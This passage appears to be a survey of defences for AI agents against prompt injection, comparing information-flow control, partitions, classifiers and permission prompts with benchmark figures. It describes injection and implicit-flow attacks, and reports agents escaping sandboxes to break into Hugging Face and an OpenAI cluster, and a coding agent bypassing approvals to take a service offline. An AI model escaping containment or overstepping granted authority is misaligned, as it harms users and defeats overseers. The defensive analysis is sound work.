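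They tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Suite | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Under the same policies, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average. The lead was 16 points with OpenAI's o1, which used the variables better. Travel was the exception with GPT-4o because the policies allowed many travel tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text only made the tasks harder.

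Some of the failures were intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, and a policy cannot distinguish this from an injection. Hiding data also led to some odd successes. In one task, the user asked the agent to change their password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without knowing what the payment was for.

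No attack succeeded against either agent with the policies on, compared with 152 against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES with them off. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, marking as untrusted every data field that one of its attacks used. Their result is good evidence that the software enforces correct labels, but no evidence that someone who didn't know the attacks in advance would have chosen the same labels.

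### Label creep

After step 3, Ana's agent can no longer make any payment in that session, even one unrelated to Carla. Labels on the context window only ever become more restrictive, a build-up called label creep. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that with |*U*| possible readers and |*T*| levels of trust, an agent's label can tighten at most |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 times. But with Ana, Ben and Carla as the readers and two levels of trust, four tightenings are enough to make everything the agent writes untrusted and off-limits to all three.

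Some of these restrictions are unnecessary, because models do not use everything they read. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. Between 12 and 14 percent of the inputs did not reach the output at all, but the usual rule still applies their labels to the output.

Their tool, Sightline, released in November 2026, estimates which inputs a model used. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the usual design of a language model) draws on earlier parts of a text. Xu and colleagues proved that an input can affect the output only through the attention it receives, at least for small changes to the input. However, a model may attend heavily to something it doesn't use, such as a separator between two passages, and an input that receives little attention can still determine the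 answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an input.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that Sightline missed about 1 percent of the real flows. At that setting, it removed 43.9 to 65.6 percent of the false flows, depending on the model. In an agent with information-flow control, Sightline removed about half of the label creep and let no attack through.

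The 1 percent figure is an average over calls similar to those used for calibration. An attacker can write something different, and might find wording that influences the model while appearing unused. A deployment that drops labels based on Sightline's output therefore loses the certainty that is the main reason to use flow control.

### Implicit flows

Labels on data can also miss implicit flows, in which an agent reveals private information through its choices. Suppose an agent reads a private test result and books an appointment with an oncologist if the result is positive, or with a family doctor if it is negative. The booking form contains nothing from the private file, but anyone who sees which clinic received the form learns the result.

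FIDES does not prevent implicit flows. It guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be two versions of the stored data that agree in their public parts, written *d₁* =ʟ *d₂*, and let *g* be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

*g*(*d₁*) =ʟ *g*(*d₂*)

An observer therefore learns nothing secret from the effects of that sequence, but may learn something secret from the agent's choice of it. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent that leak too. Costa and colleagues rejected it as impractical because an agent that had read anything secret could then take almost no publicly visible actions.

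Attackers can exploit this kind of leak. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone gives an agent a shared page that mixes real and invented records about a person and asks the agent to clean it up. The attacker learns which records are real because the agent refuses to delete them.

Girrens and Wang's SPA, from August 2026, does track implicit flows. Its planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with only six kinds of step. A checker then goes through the plan with an extra label, *pc*, for the circumstances under which each step runs. At a condition *p* with label λ(*p*), both branches get the label

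*pc′* = *pc* ⊔ λ(*p*)

and every step inside them inherits it. Both bookings would count as secret, whichever one the agent went on to make, and the checker would reject the plan unless both clinics had clearance for the result.

SPA also preserves labels between requests, which protects against poisoned memory. Suppose an agent saves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planning model receives a description of the saved invoice but not its contents. The account number is still marked untrusted, so the checker rejects any plan that uses it in a payment.

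The user may well want to pay a genuine invoice, but SPA has no exception for that. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, turning on flow control cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. The checker rejected about half of all plans, mostly because they used the output of one tool in a more sensitive one. When Girrens and Wang spread the same tasks over several requests, flow control cut completion from 62.5 to 35.3 percent.

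### Declassification and endorsement

An agent that acts on outside information needs exceptions to information-flow rules. One kind, declassification, marks secret data as releasable, and another, endorsement, marks untrusted data as trusted. Every exception replaces a guarantee with somebody's judgement, so designers try to limit what each one allows. Accepting a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text is a small endorsement because it lets through only one bit. A related principle, robust declassification, allows the release of secrets only when the decision came from trusted text. Under this principle, the agent could send Carla the budget if Ana asked it to, but not if the request came only from Carla's email.

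Kolluri and colleagues let the user make endorsements. Their agent, Prudentia (February 2026), is built on FIDES, but its planning model is given the labels and policies and has to justify opening a variable first. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a sensitive action. If the user endorses the email before the agent opens it, the user gives one approval instead of ten.

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed a person 7.3 times across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 41.3 times for FIDES. Both agents completed about 80 percent of the tasks when a person was available. Without help, Prudentia completed 72.7 percent and FIDES 57.1 percent. Prudentia also needed a person less often than FIDES with o4-mini (19.2 times versus 36.8), but more often with GPT-4o (23.8 versus 7.8). It processed at least twice as much text as FIDES, and up to six times as much with o4-mini.

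These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user answers correctly. A careless endorsement can do more damage than a careless approval because it makes the system trust every instruction in the email. Kolluri and colleagues left out an equivalent option for declassification because whether to reveal private information depends heavily on the situation. Instead, the user approves each disclosure separately.

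When Kravchenko and colleagues' APPA refuses an agent's call, it reports what would make the call acceptable. The agent might have to complete an earlier step first, get permission for that exact call, or pass the data through a trusted program that removes the sensitive parts. The agent can also open a child branch, in which a copy of it reads the untrusted material and returns only fields that the parent specified in advance, such as a ticket number and a severity level. The parent never reads the material, so its label can stay the same. A hijacked child can still return a false value of the right type, so the company running the system has to decide whether to trust what the child returns.

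APPA checks both the agent's current label and the label that a call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single step. A system that checked only the agent's label before the call would allow the email.

No attack on APPA succeeded in 1,320 runs of 44 tasks with three models. APPA completed 64.2 to 91 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. With enforcement off, 30.0 to 39.5 percent of attacks succeeded on the 20 tasks that simulated company work. Removing the ways around a block greatly reduced task completion. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion of the company tasks fell from nearly 90 percent to 56.5 percent without child branches, and to 35.0 percent when the software no longer suggested remedies.

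A model can also decide whether to declassify data. In Shim and colleagues' FlowSeal, a separate model compares each outgoing text with the protected records and judges whether it reveals them. That model does not receive the conversation, so an attacker cannot use the conversation to manipulate it. FlowSeal kept leakage between 0 and 3.3 percent and completed 72.4 percent of legitimate tasks.

### The limits of AgentDojo

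Much of this evidence comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark whose attacks fail against recent models. Zhou and colleagues combined each of the 21 Slack tasks with each of five injections to make 105 attacks, and worded the injections in three ways. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. All 105 attacks failed against every model in both ELBA and CaMeL, even with every policy turned off, so a policy that did nothing would have received a perfect score.

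Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation for this reason. They add that its tasks are short and usually end soon after the agent reads something untrusted, so the benchmark cannot test whether the agent could have kept working. SPA's results look peculiar for the same reason. Flow control reduced the number of successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none, but it also cut the number of tasks SPA completed by nearly half.

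AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, so the models may still be vulnerable to an attacker who revises failed attempts, as Damianakis and Psounis's attacking model did. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran a test in which every injection worked. Whenever one of ELBA's agents received an injected instruction, their software deleted the agent's real task and left only the attacker's text.

Between 16 and 42 percent of these attacks succeeded with policies off, depending on the model, and none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with policies on. However, the share of tasks completed also fell with policies on, for example from 71.2 to 47.8 percent with Claude Opus 4.7. This is a fairer test because flow control is meant for cases where the model obeys the attacker. The ordinary AgentDojo scores are still useful for measuring how much legitimate work a set of policies prevents.

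### Who writes the labels

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that none let users mark data as trusted or untrusted, although eight research papers had proposed ways to do so. Fourteen let users write rules, but these are often plain sentences that the model itself has to interpret, so they offer little protection once an injection has hijacked the model. Software can enforce rules written in a formal language, but Wang and colleagues consider such languages too difficult for ordinary developers, let alone other users. Models cannot yet write the rules reliably either. AgentSpec, a system that uses a model to write them, missed nearly 30 percent of the rules it needed.

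The work therefore falls mostly to the people who build and deploy an agent, though software can infer some labels. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though one of them may already have shared it more widely. They label the user's request as trusted and public by default. The public label would be wrong for a request to find a divorce lawyer near Leeds, because the request itself reveals private information.

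APPA lets companies add labels gradually. The output of an unlabelled tool counts as "unknown", and the agent can work with it until a sensitive action depends on it. At that point an approved program has to supply a label, or the software blocks the action.

Users soon notice when labels and policies are too strict, because legitimate work gets blocked, but overly permissive ones can make an agent appear to perform well. To compare with APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues set up an agent that used FIDES's label tracking with a policy of their own, which did not cover information passing from the agent's memory to the user. Under ordinary prompts, this agent completed all 150 runs of the memory tasks, while APPA completed 71. When the prompts encouraged the models to follow instructions found in the data, 103 of 150 memory attacks on the FIDES-based agent succeeded.

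## Partition, flow control and trained resistance compared

Developers who rely on training rather than labels or a partition usually add a classifier, a second model that checks what the agent reads or does. This approach leaves the agent able to do the most tasks and requires the least of users. It doesn't guarantee security, although the best models now resist every injection in some published tests.

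| | Strict partition | Information-flow control | Trained resistance with a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Private data and outside text cannot cross, except where someone allows it | Labelled data cannot reach a tool or person that a policy forbids | None, but attacks succeed less often |
| Holds against | Any outsider, even one who controls the model | The same, if the labels and policies are correct | Attacks similar to those in training and testing |
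| Tasks lost | Those that need private data and a live website together | Those in which a restrictive label reaches a sensitive action | Few, though the classifier blocks some harmless actions |
| Set-up work | Users or administrators separate accounts, storage and networks | Developers label data and write policies, and users may approve exceptions | The model's developer does nearly all of it |
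| Signs of a mistake | Blocked work if the rules are too strict, often none if something still crosses | Blocked work if the policies are too strict, often none if they are too loose | A needless refusal, or an attack that looks like an ordinary action |
| Outside check | Inspect credentials and network rules, and try to get data across | Read the policies and test the software that enforces them | Attack the agent many times |

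Partitions and flow control also depend on the enforcing software having no serious flaws.

### Planning the trip three ways

Under a strict partition, the user in Leeds carries dates and prices between two agents and types the passport and card details into an ordinary browser. An agent with flow control could make the booking itself. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, describe a flow-control system for such tasks called GAAP, using a flight check-in as their example. It would handle the Lisbon trip roughly like this:

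1. The agent reads the calendar and the mailbox, and GAAP labels what it finds.
2. The agent searches for flights on two weekends. The dates come from the calendar, so GAAP asks the user whether the travel site may have them. It saves the answer and doesn't ask again about the same data and the same site.
3. To book, the agent's program refers to the passport number by name. GAAP fetches the number from a private store and asks whether the airline may have it.
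4. The user asks the agent to forward the airline's confirmation to the friend. GAAP has a record that the airline knows the passport number, so it treats the confirmation as possibly containing it and asks whether the friend may see it.

The user answers several questions but copies nothing. Somebody first has to annotate each travel site's tools, though, to record who sees the data they receive. An email, for instance, goes to the mail provider as well as the recipient. Stanley and colleagues hope for a public library of annotations that anyone could audit. In their tests, GAAP blocked every disclosure attack but reduced task success by up to 10 percent.

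GAAP's guarantee holds even if the model and the user's own prompt are compromised, but it covers only secrecy, so a hostile hotel page could still steer the agent to a worse room. FIDES and CaMeL can block a payment that depends on untrusted text, but they need data to be correctly labelled as trusted or untrusted. Almost every hotel booking depends on text the hotel wrote, so the user would often have to approve the choice.

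With trained resistance, the user makes one request, and a single agent reads the mail, compares prices, books a flight and updates the calendar. If the fare goes up, the agent can check the calendar and pick another flight straight away. But a hidden instruction on one travel site could expose the whole mailbox if the model obeys it and the classifier misses the result.

### How the arrangement of agents affects label creep

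A system can also combine separation with flow control by dividing labelled data among several agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces label creep when nobody can declassify anything.

The simulator contains no language model. It represents a task as a set of tool calls, some of which need the output of others. It divides the calls among 5 to 20 agents and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call gets a high-sensitivity label and keeps it for the rest of the task. Any agent that uses or relays that agent's results also gets the label.

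Utility loss is the share of calls that introduce a high label or run under one. For a task τ and a network of agents *G*:

*L*(τ, *G*) = (number of high-sensitivity calls) / (total number of calls)

Some of this loss comes from the task itself. Gregory and colleagues therefore compared each network with an ideal one, *G*ₘᵢₙ, which directly links every pair of agents that need each other's results and has no other links. The difference is the excess loss:

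*L*ₑₓ(τ, *G*) = *L*(τ, *G*) − *L*(τ, *G*ₘᵢₙ)

The Lisbon trip can be treated as five calls: read the calendar, read the mailbox, search for flights, search for hotels and add a calendar entry. Only the first two are sensitive. If one agent does everything and starts with those two, all five calls run under a high label, and the loss is 100 percent. If a second agent does the searches, knowing only the month that the user typed, only the two reads and the calendar entry run under a high label, and the loss is 60 percent. But if the searches need the free weekends from the calendar, those dates keep their high label, so the searches run under it too and the loss returns to 100 percent.

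Gregory and colleagues compared four standard layouts and five random networks. The standard layouts were a mesh, in which every agent has a link to every other; a star, in which all messages pass through a central agent; a ring; and a hierarchy with managers. Most of the experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each, run in many different orders.

With five working agents and four sensitive calls, excess loss was about 5 percentage points in the star, 4 in the hierarchy and 3 in the ring. The mesh matched the ideal network. The difference comes from relaying, because an agent that passes on sensitive results picks up their label. Across the nine layouts, denser networks almost always lost less, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between loss and density (the share of possible links that exist).

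Using more agents also reduced the loss, because labels built up separately in each agent's context. But it created more links to monitor, which the study treats as the downside of the added security. A mesh has 10 links with 5 agents and 190 with 20. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise, but their 5-agent example still had 70 percent of all possible links.

The next test varied how tools were allocated. Half of the 20 calls were sensitive, and the simulator either scattered these calls at random or concentrated them in particular agents. Concentrating them reduced the loss in every layout. The ideal network benefited most, so the other layouts' excess loss over the ideal network's grew even as their total loss fell.

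This supports putting the mailbox, the calendar and the private files with one agent, a central choice in a partition. The results for the star also suggest keeping a central coordinator from reading messages from both sides. However, no arrangement removed the loss, which could never fall below 50 percent when half the calls were sensitive. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems will still need declassification.

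The measure probably overstates the practical harm, because a call under a high label can still succeed. For example, adding a private appointment to a private calendar is harmless. The simulator also has only two labels, both for secrecy, and nobody has yet checked its results against real agents.

### Dividing duties instead of data

Separation of duties, a principle from accounting, requires that nobody both proposes and approves a sensitive action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applied it to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action, and a gate with fixed rules approves it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor checks that an approved action is unchanged before running it, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards.

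Jing compared several versions on 117 disguised attacks and 54 ordinary tasks:

| Configuration | Attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the last large drop, even though it has no information about who proposed or approved an action. In a separate experiment with 88 harmful commands, 45 got through only when the sandbox was off, and none got through only when it was on. These results favour the kind of blunt restriction a partition relies on.

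The sandbox also caused all the denials. According to Jing, this happened because the gate allowed the agent to write to folders that the sandbox protected, so matching the two sets of rules might recover some of the lost work. Both figures in the last row come mostly from a simulation of the sandbox. In tests on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6 percent) got through, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted.

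Jing also gave three models a written instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action, with no gate or sandbox. Between 89.8 percent (Claude Opus 5) and 100 percent (GPT-6 Astra) of the disguised attacks got through. But Jing counted every request for approval as approved, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own requests, so the figures would be lower if a careful person answered. They are evidence against relying on a written instruction, but little evidence of how well training protects a model from text planted by a stranger.

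### The evidence for trained resistance

Anthropic relies heavily on training and classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, a classifier blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Other checks scan web pages and tool results for injections. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, partly because it caught dangerous commands far more often than people answering permission prompts did.

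Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack could have led to harms such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

| Model | Attacks that worked with the classifier on | Attacks that worked without it |
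|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not part of the comparison, so the attacks were new to every model tested. It used the same browser connection for both products and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its classifier shortly before Anthropic published the results.

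The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a classifier. Attacks succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time across three models, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so the test gives little evidence about what auto mode adds. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence for classifiers, since OpenAI's classifier prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

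Anthropic also reported that Opus 5's largest improvement in agent safety over its predecessor was in resisting injections. No attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If results like these hold up in practice, many users could reasonably decide that a partition's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Training also helps against attacks that a partition doesn't stop, such as an instruction hidden in a client's contract that tells the agent to falsify a summary.

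### Persistent attackers

A fixed set of tests cannot measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. The test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, so it is closer to a sample of 72 attacks than of 720. Even if those 72 were a random sample of all attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. Real attackers also do not choose attacks at random. They can keep revising an attack against the model they want to hijack, whereas Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model.

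Attacks succeed more often when attackers can try repeatedly. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8 percent against Fable 5, according to The Decoder. VentureBeat reports a much larger effect in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1 percent. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Newer models are much more robust, but a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

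Besides fixed tests, Anthropic tests its browser extension with an internal attacker that tries and combines many techniques. It also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic used the findings to improve it. The attacks were unusually hostile, so neither figure is the miss rate in everyday use.

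Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small number of trials, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* (2026). Rehberger said Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

Willison (2026) later added, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Training a model to ignore such instructions therefore does not stop every attack that begins with untrusted content. In a strict partition, the same attack on an internet-mode agent would have reached a machine with no private data.

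### Finding and fixing mistakes

A missing rule is harder to notice than one that is too strict, as Cline's shared cache showed. Jing found four faults in the separation-of-duties system, all by running tests rather than reviewing the design. One fault made two kinds of action always fail, which looked like extra caution. Another let an agent reuse an old approval, and the records looked normal. An outsider who only reads the rules of a partition or a flow-control system could miss such faults.

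A fault, once found, is easier to fix in an explicit rule than in a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, lists three advantages of explicit policies. People can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, check the rules and the software that enforces them against a specification, and tighten a policy without accidentally permitting something it used to forbid.

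Classifiers lack this last property. In Apollo's retest, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. An outsider would therefore have to test each new version.

A partition is the easiest of the three to check. An auditor can list what each agent can log in to, look for shared storage, and try to send a harmless file from one side to the other. Checking flow control also means deciding whether its policies match what the user wants, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats as an unsolved research problem. For example, software can enforce a ban on sharing "sensitive" data only after somebody has defined "sensitive".

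A sceptic could reply that capable agents will escape any enclosure. In 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating agents with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents communicated between separate sandboxes and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, all without an outside attacker directing them.

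*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to incomplete isolation, because the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf and store data that several agents could change. A partition with the same shared service would have the same vulnerability. But OpenAI has far more security expertise than most organisations that might set up a partition, so the incident is also a reason to use a well-trained model on both sides of the partition.

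### Who prefers what

None of the companies and researchers in this debate rejects model training. They disagree mainly about whether an agent that reads private data and uses the live web should run without supervision once its model is good enough.

Willison prefers to remove dangerous capabilities. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the task. He wants a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. After Rehberger's attack, he endorsed sandboxes, restricted network access and keeping credentials away from agents. He also welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode (*OpenAI Help*,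 2026).

Meta presents its Rule of Two as an interim measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, so strong evidence of trained resistance could change its advice. For now, it prefers conventional software restrictions and human approval. It expects human approval to work badly for agents that run in the background, and is researching whether other AI systems could supervise them.

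OpenAI prefers to limit the damage from a successful attack. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so software caps the refunds. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss well-developed injections because recognising one is like recognising a lie without knowing the context. In testing, one deceptive email from 2025 worked on ChatGPT half the time. ChatGPT therefore uses a mechanism called Safe Url, meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then asks the user for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

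OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) accepts using models to advise on unclear cases, but never as the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically. Yet it warns that inconvenient controls can push people towards less closely managed tools.

Anthropic goes furthest in trusting the model and its classifier by default. It wants agents to work for hours without interruption, and it reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, which also gives it a commercial reason to prefer fewer restrictions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps, although its published safety figures cover only Claude Code. It acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

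By contrast, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted however well it performs. It recommends sandboxes that give an agent only the access it needs, and flow control that restricts how the agent uses that access. The reason is a conjecture, based on the record of earlier defences, that persistent attackers will always find a way past a model's ability to separate instructions from data. The results for Opus 5 do not refute this conjecture, because a fixed test cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

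## How users drift into mixed setups

A partition protects people only while they keep to it. Software outside the model can enforce the two modes, but someone must be able to change that software's settings, and on a personal computer that is usually the user. Many mixed setups probably result from small changes that each made sense for the user's task at the time.

### From two agents to one

Suppose the user in Leeds starts with two properly separated agents. While answering the friend's email in private-data mode, the user adds a web-search connector to check a train time. The check takes a minute, but the user leaves the connector on afterward. In every later session, the agent that opens the mailbox can also read strangers' web pages and send requests to their servers.

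*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes how this happens in an office. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for plugging connectors into agents. A product manager might use it to connect an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, a mailbox and a customer support system for everyday work. An instruction planted in any one of them could then lead the agent to leak data from the others. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrated such a theft with a weather connector that could not query the bank itself but got the agent to do so through a banking connector.

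Access also outlasts the task it was granted for. OpenClaw's permissions can remain valid across sessions, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), and the agent may later use them in ways the user does not expect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents and attributes 44 to authority that had stretched beyond its original purpose. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it skip the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The collection covers only reported failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

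If the agent asks before every web request, the user will sooner or later choose "don't ask again", which can make a temporary exception permanent. People may seldom revisit such choices. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58 percent of 6,145 agent configuration files had exactly one commit, so nobody had saved a change since adding the file. This is only indirect evidence, because hardly any of the files set permissions.

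Users can switch off ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode for one chat without changing the general setting. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser* points out that in Atlas, by contrast, the mode a user chose first, logged in or logged out, became the default for later agent sessions. Someone who first chose logged-in mode for one shopping trip would probably keep using it afterward.

The last two routes, shared memory and changed defaults, don't require users to decide to mix anything. Zenity's researchers planted a false memory in an ordinary ChatGPT session and found that Atlas used it too, so the two programs would have been connected even for a user who kept them separate. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, people who had chosen a different mode could see a one-time prompt about switching. In auto mode, users who had relied on being asked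 before a command contacted a new server rely on a classifier instead, although the mode does not itself connect private data to the internet. Governments have similarly relaxed rules for split office networks.

### The arithmetic of adding connectors

If each of *n* connectors is equally likely to be private or internet-facing, the chance that all of them fall on the same side is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

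For six connectors this is 1/32, or about 3 percent. Someone who picked six at random and gave them all to one agent would have a mixed setup 97 percent of the time.

Real connectors are not evenly split between private data and the internet. Some, like a mailbox, involve both, and others, like a unit converter, involve neither. People also choose connectors to suit their work. A researcher who uses an agent only to search public archives may add six internet connectors and no private ones, while someone who answers customers' questions needs both kinds from the start. The formula also counts all installed connectors, which may be more than any one session uses.

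The security company Pynt offers more realistic proportions. It found that 72 percent of connectors exposed a sensitive capability, such as working with files, 13 percent accepted untrusted input, and 9 percent did both. Yosef, in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Pynt's report on the study, puts the share of high-risk combinations at 9 percent with one connector, 52 percent with three and 92 percent with ten. Those totals are what random selection would give if the three groups do not overlap:

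*P*(*n*) = 1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

Here 0.78 is the share of connectors that take no untrusted input, 0.19 is the share with no sensitive capability, and 0.06 is the share with neither untrusted input nor a sensitive capability. Pynt therefore seems to have calculated the totals rather than observed them in users' setups.

| Connectors in one agent | Chance of a mix, even split | Chance of a high-risk combination, Pynt's proportions |
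|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 75% | 52% |
| 6 | 97% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 92% |

The even split overstates the danger of having six connectors. It also misses the danger of having only one, since a single connector may give an agent both private data and internet access. Neither column shows the chance of an attack.

### How Claude Code users loosen their permissions

When Anthropic announced the new default, it reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

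Many users also set up their agents to skip permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5 percent allow every shell command and another 43 percent allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Nearly half of active users have therefore in effect switched off prompts for commands if those percentages are of all active users, or about a quarter if they are of users with a rule. Also, 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks.

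Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches modes. A forgotten exception could therefore take effect again months later.

To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

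Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. However, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version missed 81 percent of overreaching actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks.

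The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that prompts work badly. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is harder to attribute to these problems, because the early and late prompts came from the same artificial setting. The decline fits what Willison calls confirmation fatigue. A partition whose only barrier is an "Allow internet access?" prompt would therefore probably weaken during a working day.

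### Measuring mixing itself

Loosened permissions are an imperfect sign that a user has given one agent both private data and internet access. A developer who bypasses every permission check inside a disposable container with no secrets does not have a mixed setup, and Anthropic recommends using the bypass only in such containers. A user who reads every permission prompt may still have connected a mailbox and a web browser to the same agent.

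The figure for loosening is much lower in shared project files. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public code repositories and found broad permission to run commands in 2.5 percent of them, or 12.6 percent of those with any settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points). This does not contradict Anthropic's figures, because people probably keep their most convenient exceptions in personal settings, which they don't publish.

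The most direct count of mixed setups comes from an assessment of 100 commercial and public agents, reported in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). It found that 98 percent of them combined private data, untrusted content and outbound actions. Users of these products start with a mixed setup rather than drifting into one. The assessment also found that the same platform could score very differently depending on how it was configured, so the 98 percent figure is weak evidence of what customers actually run.

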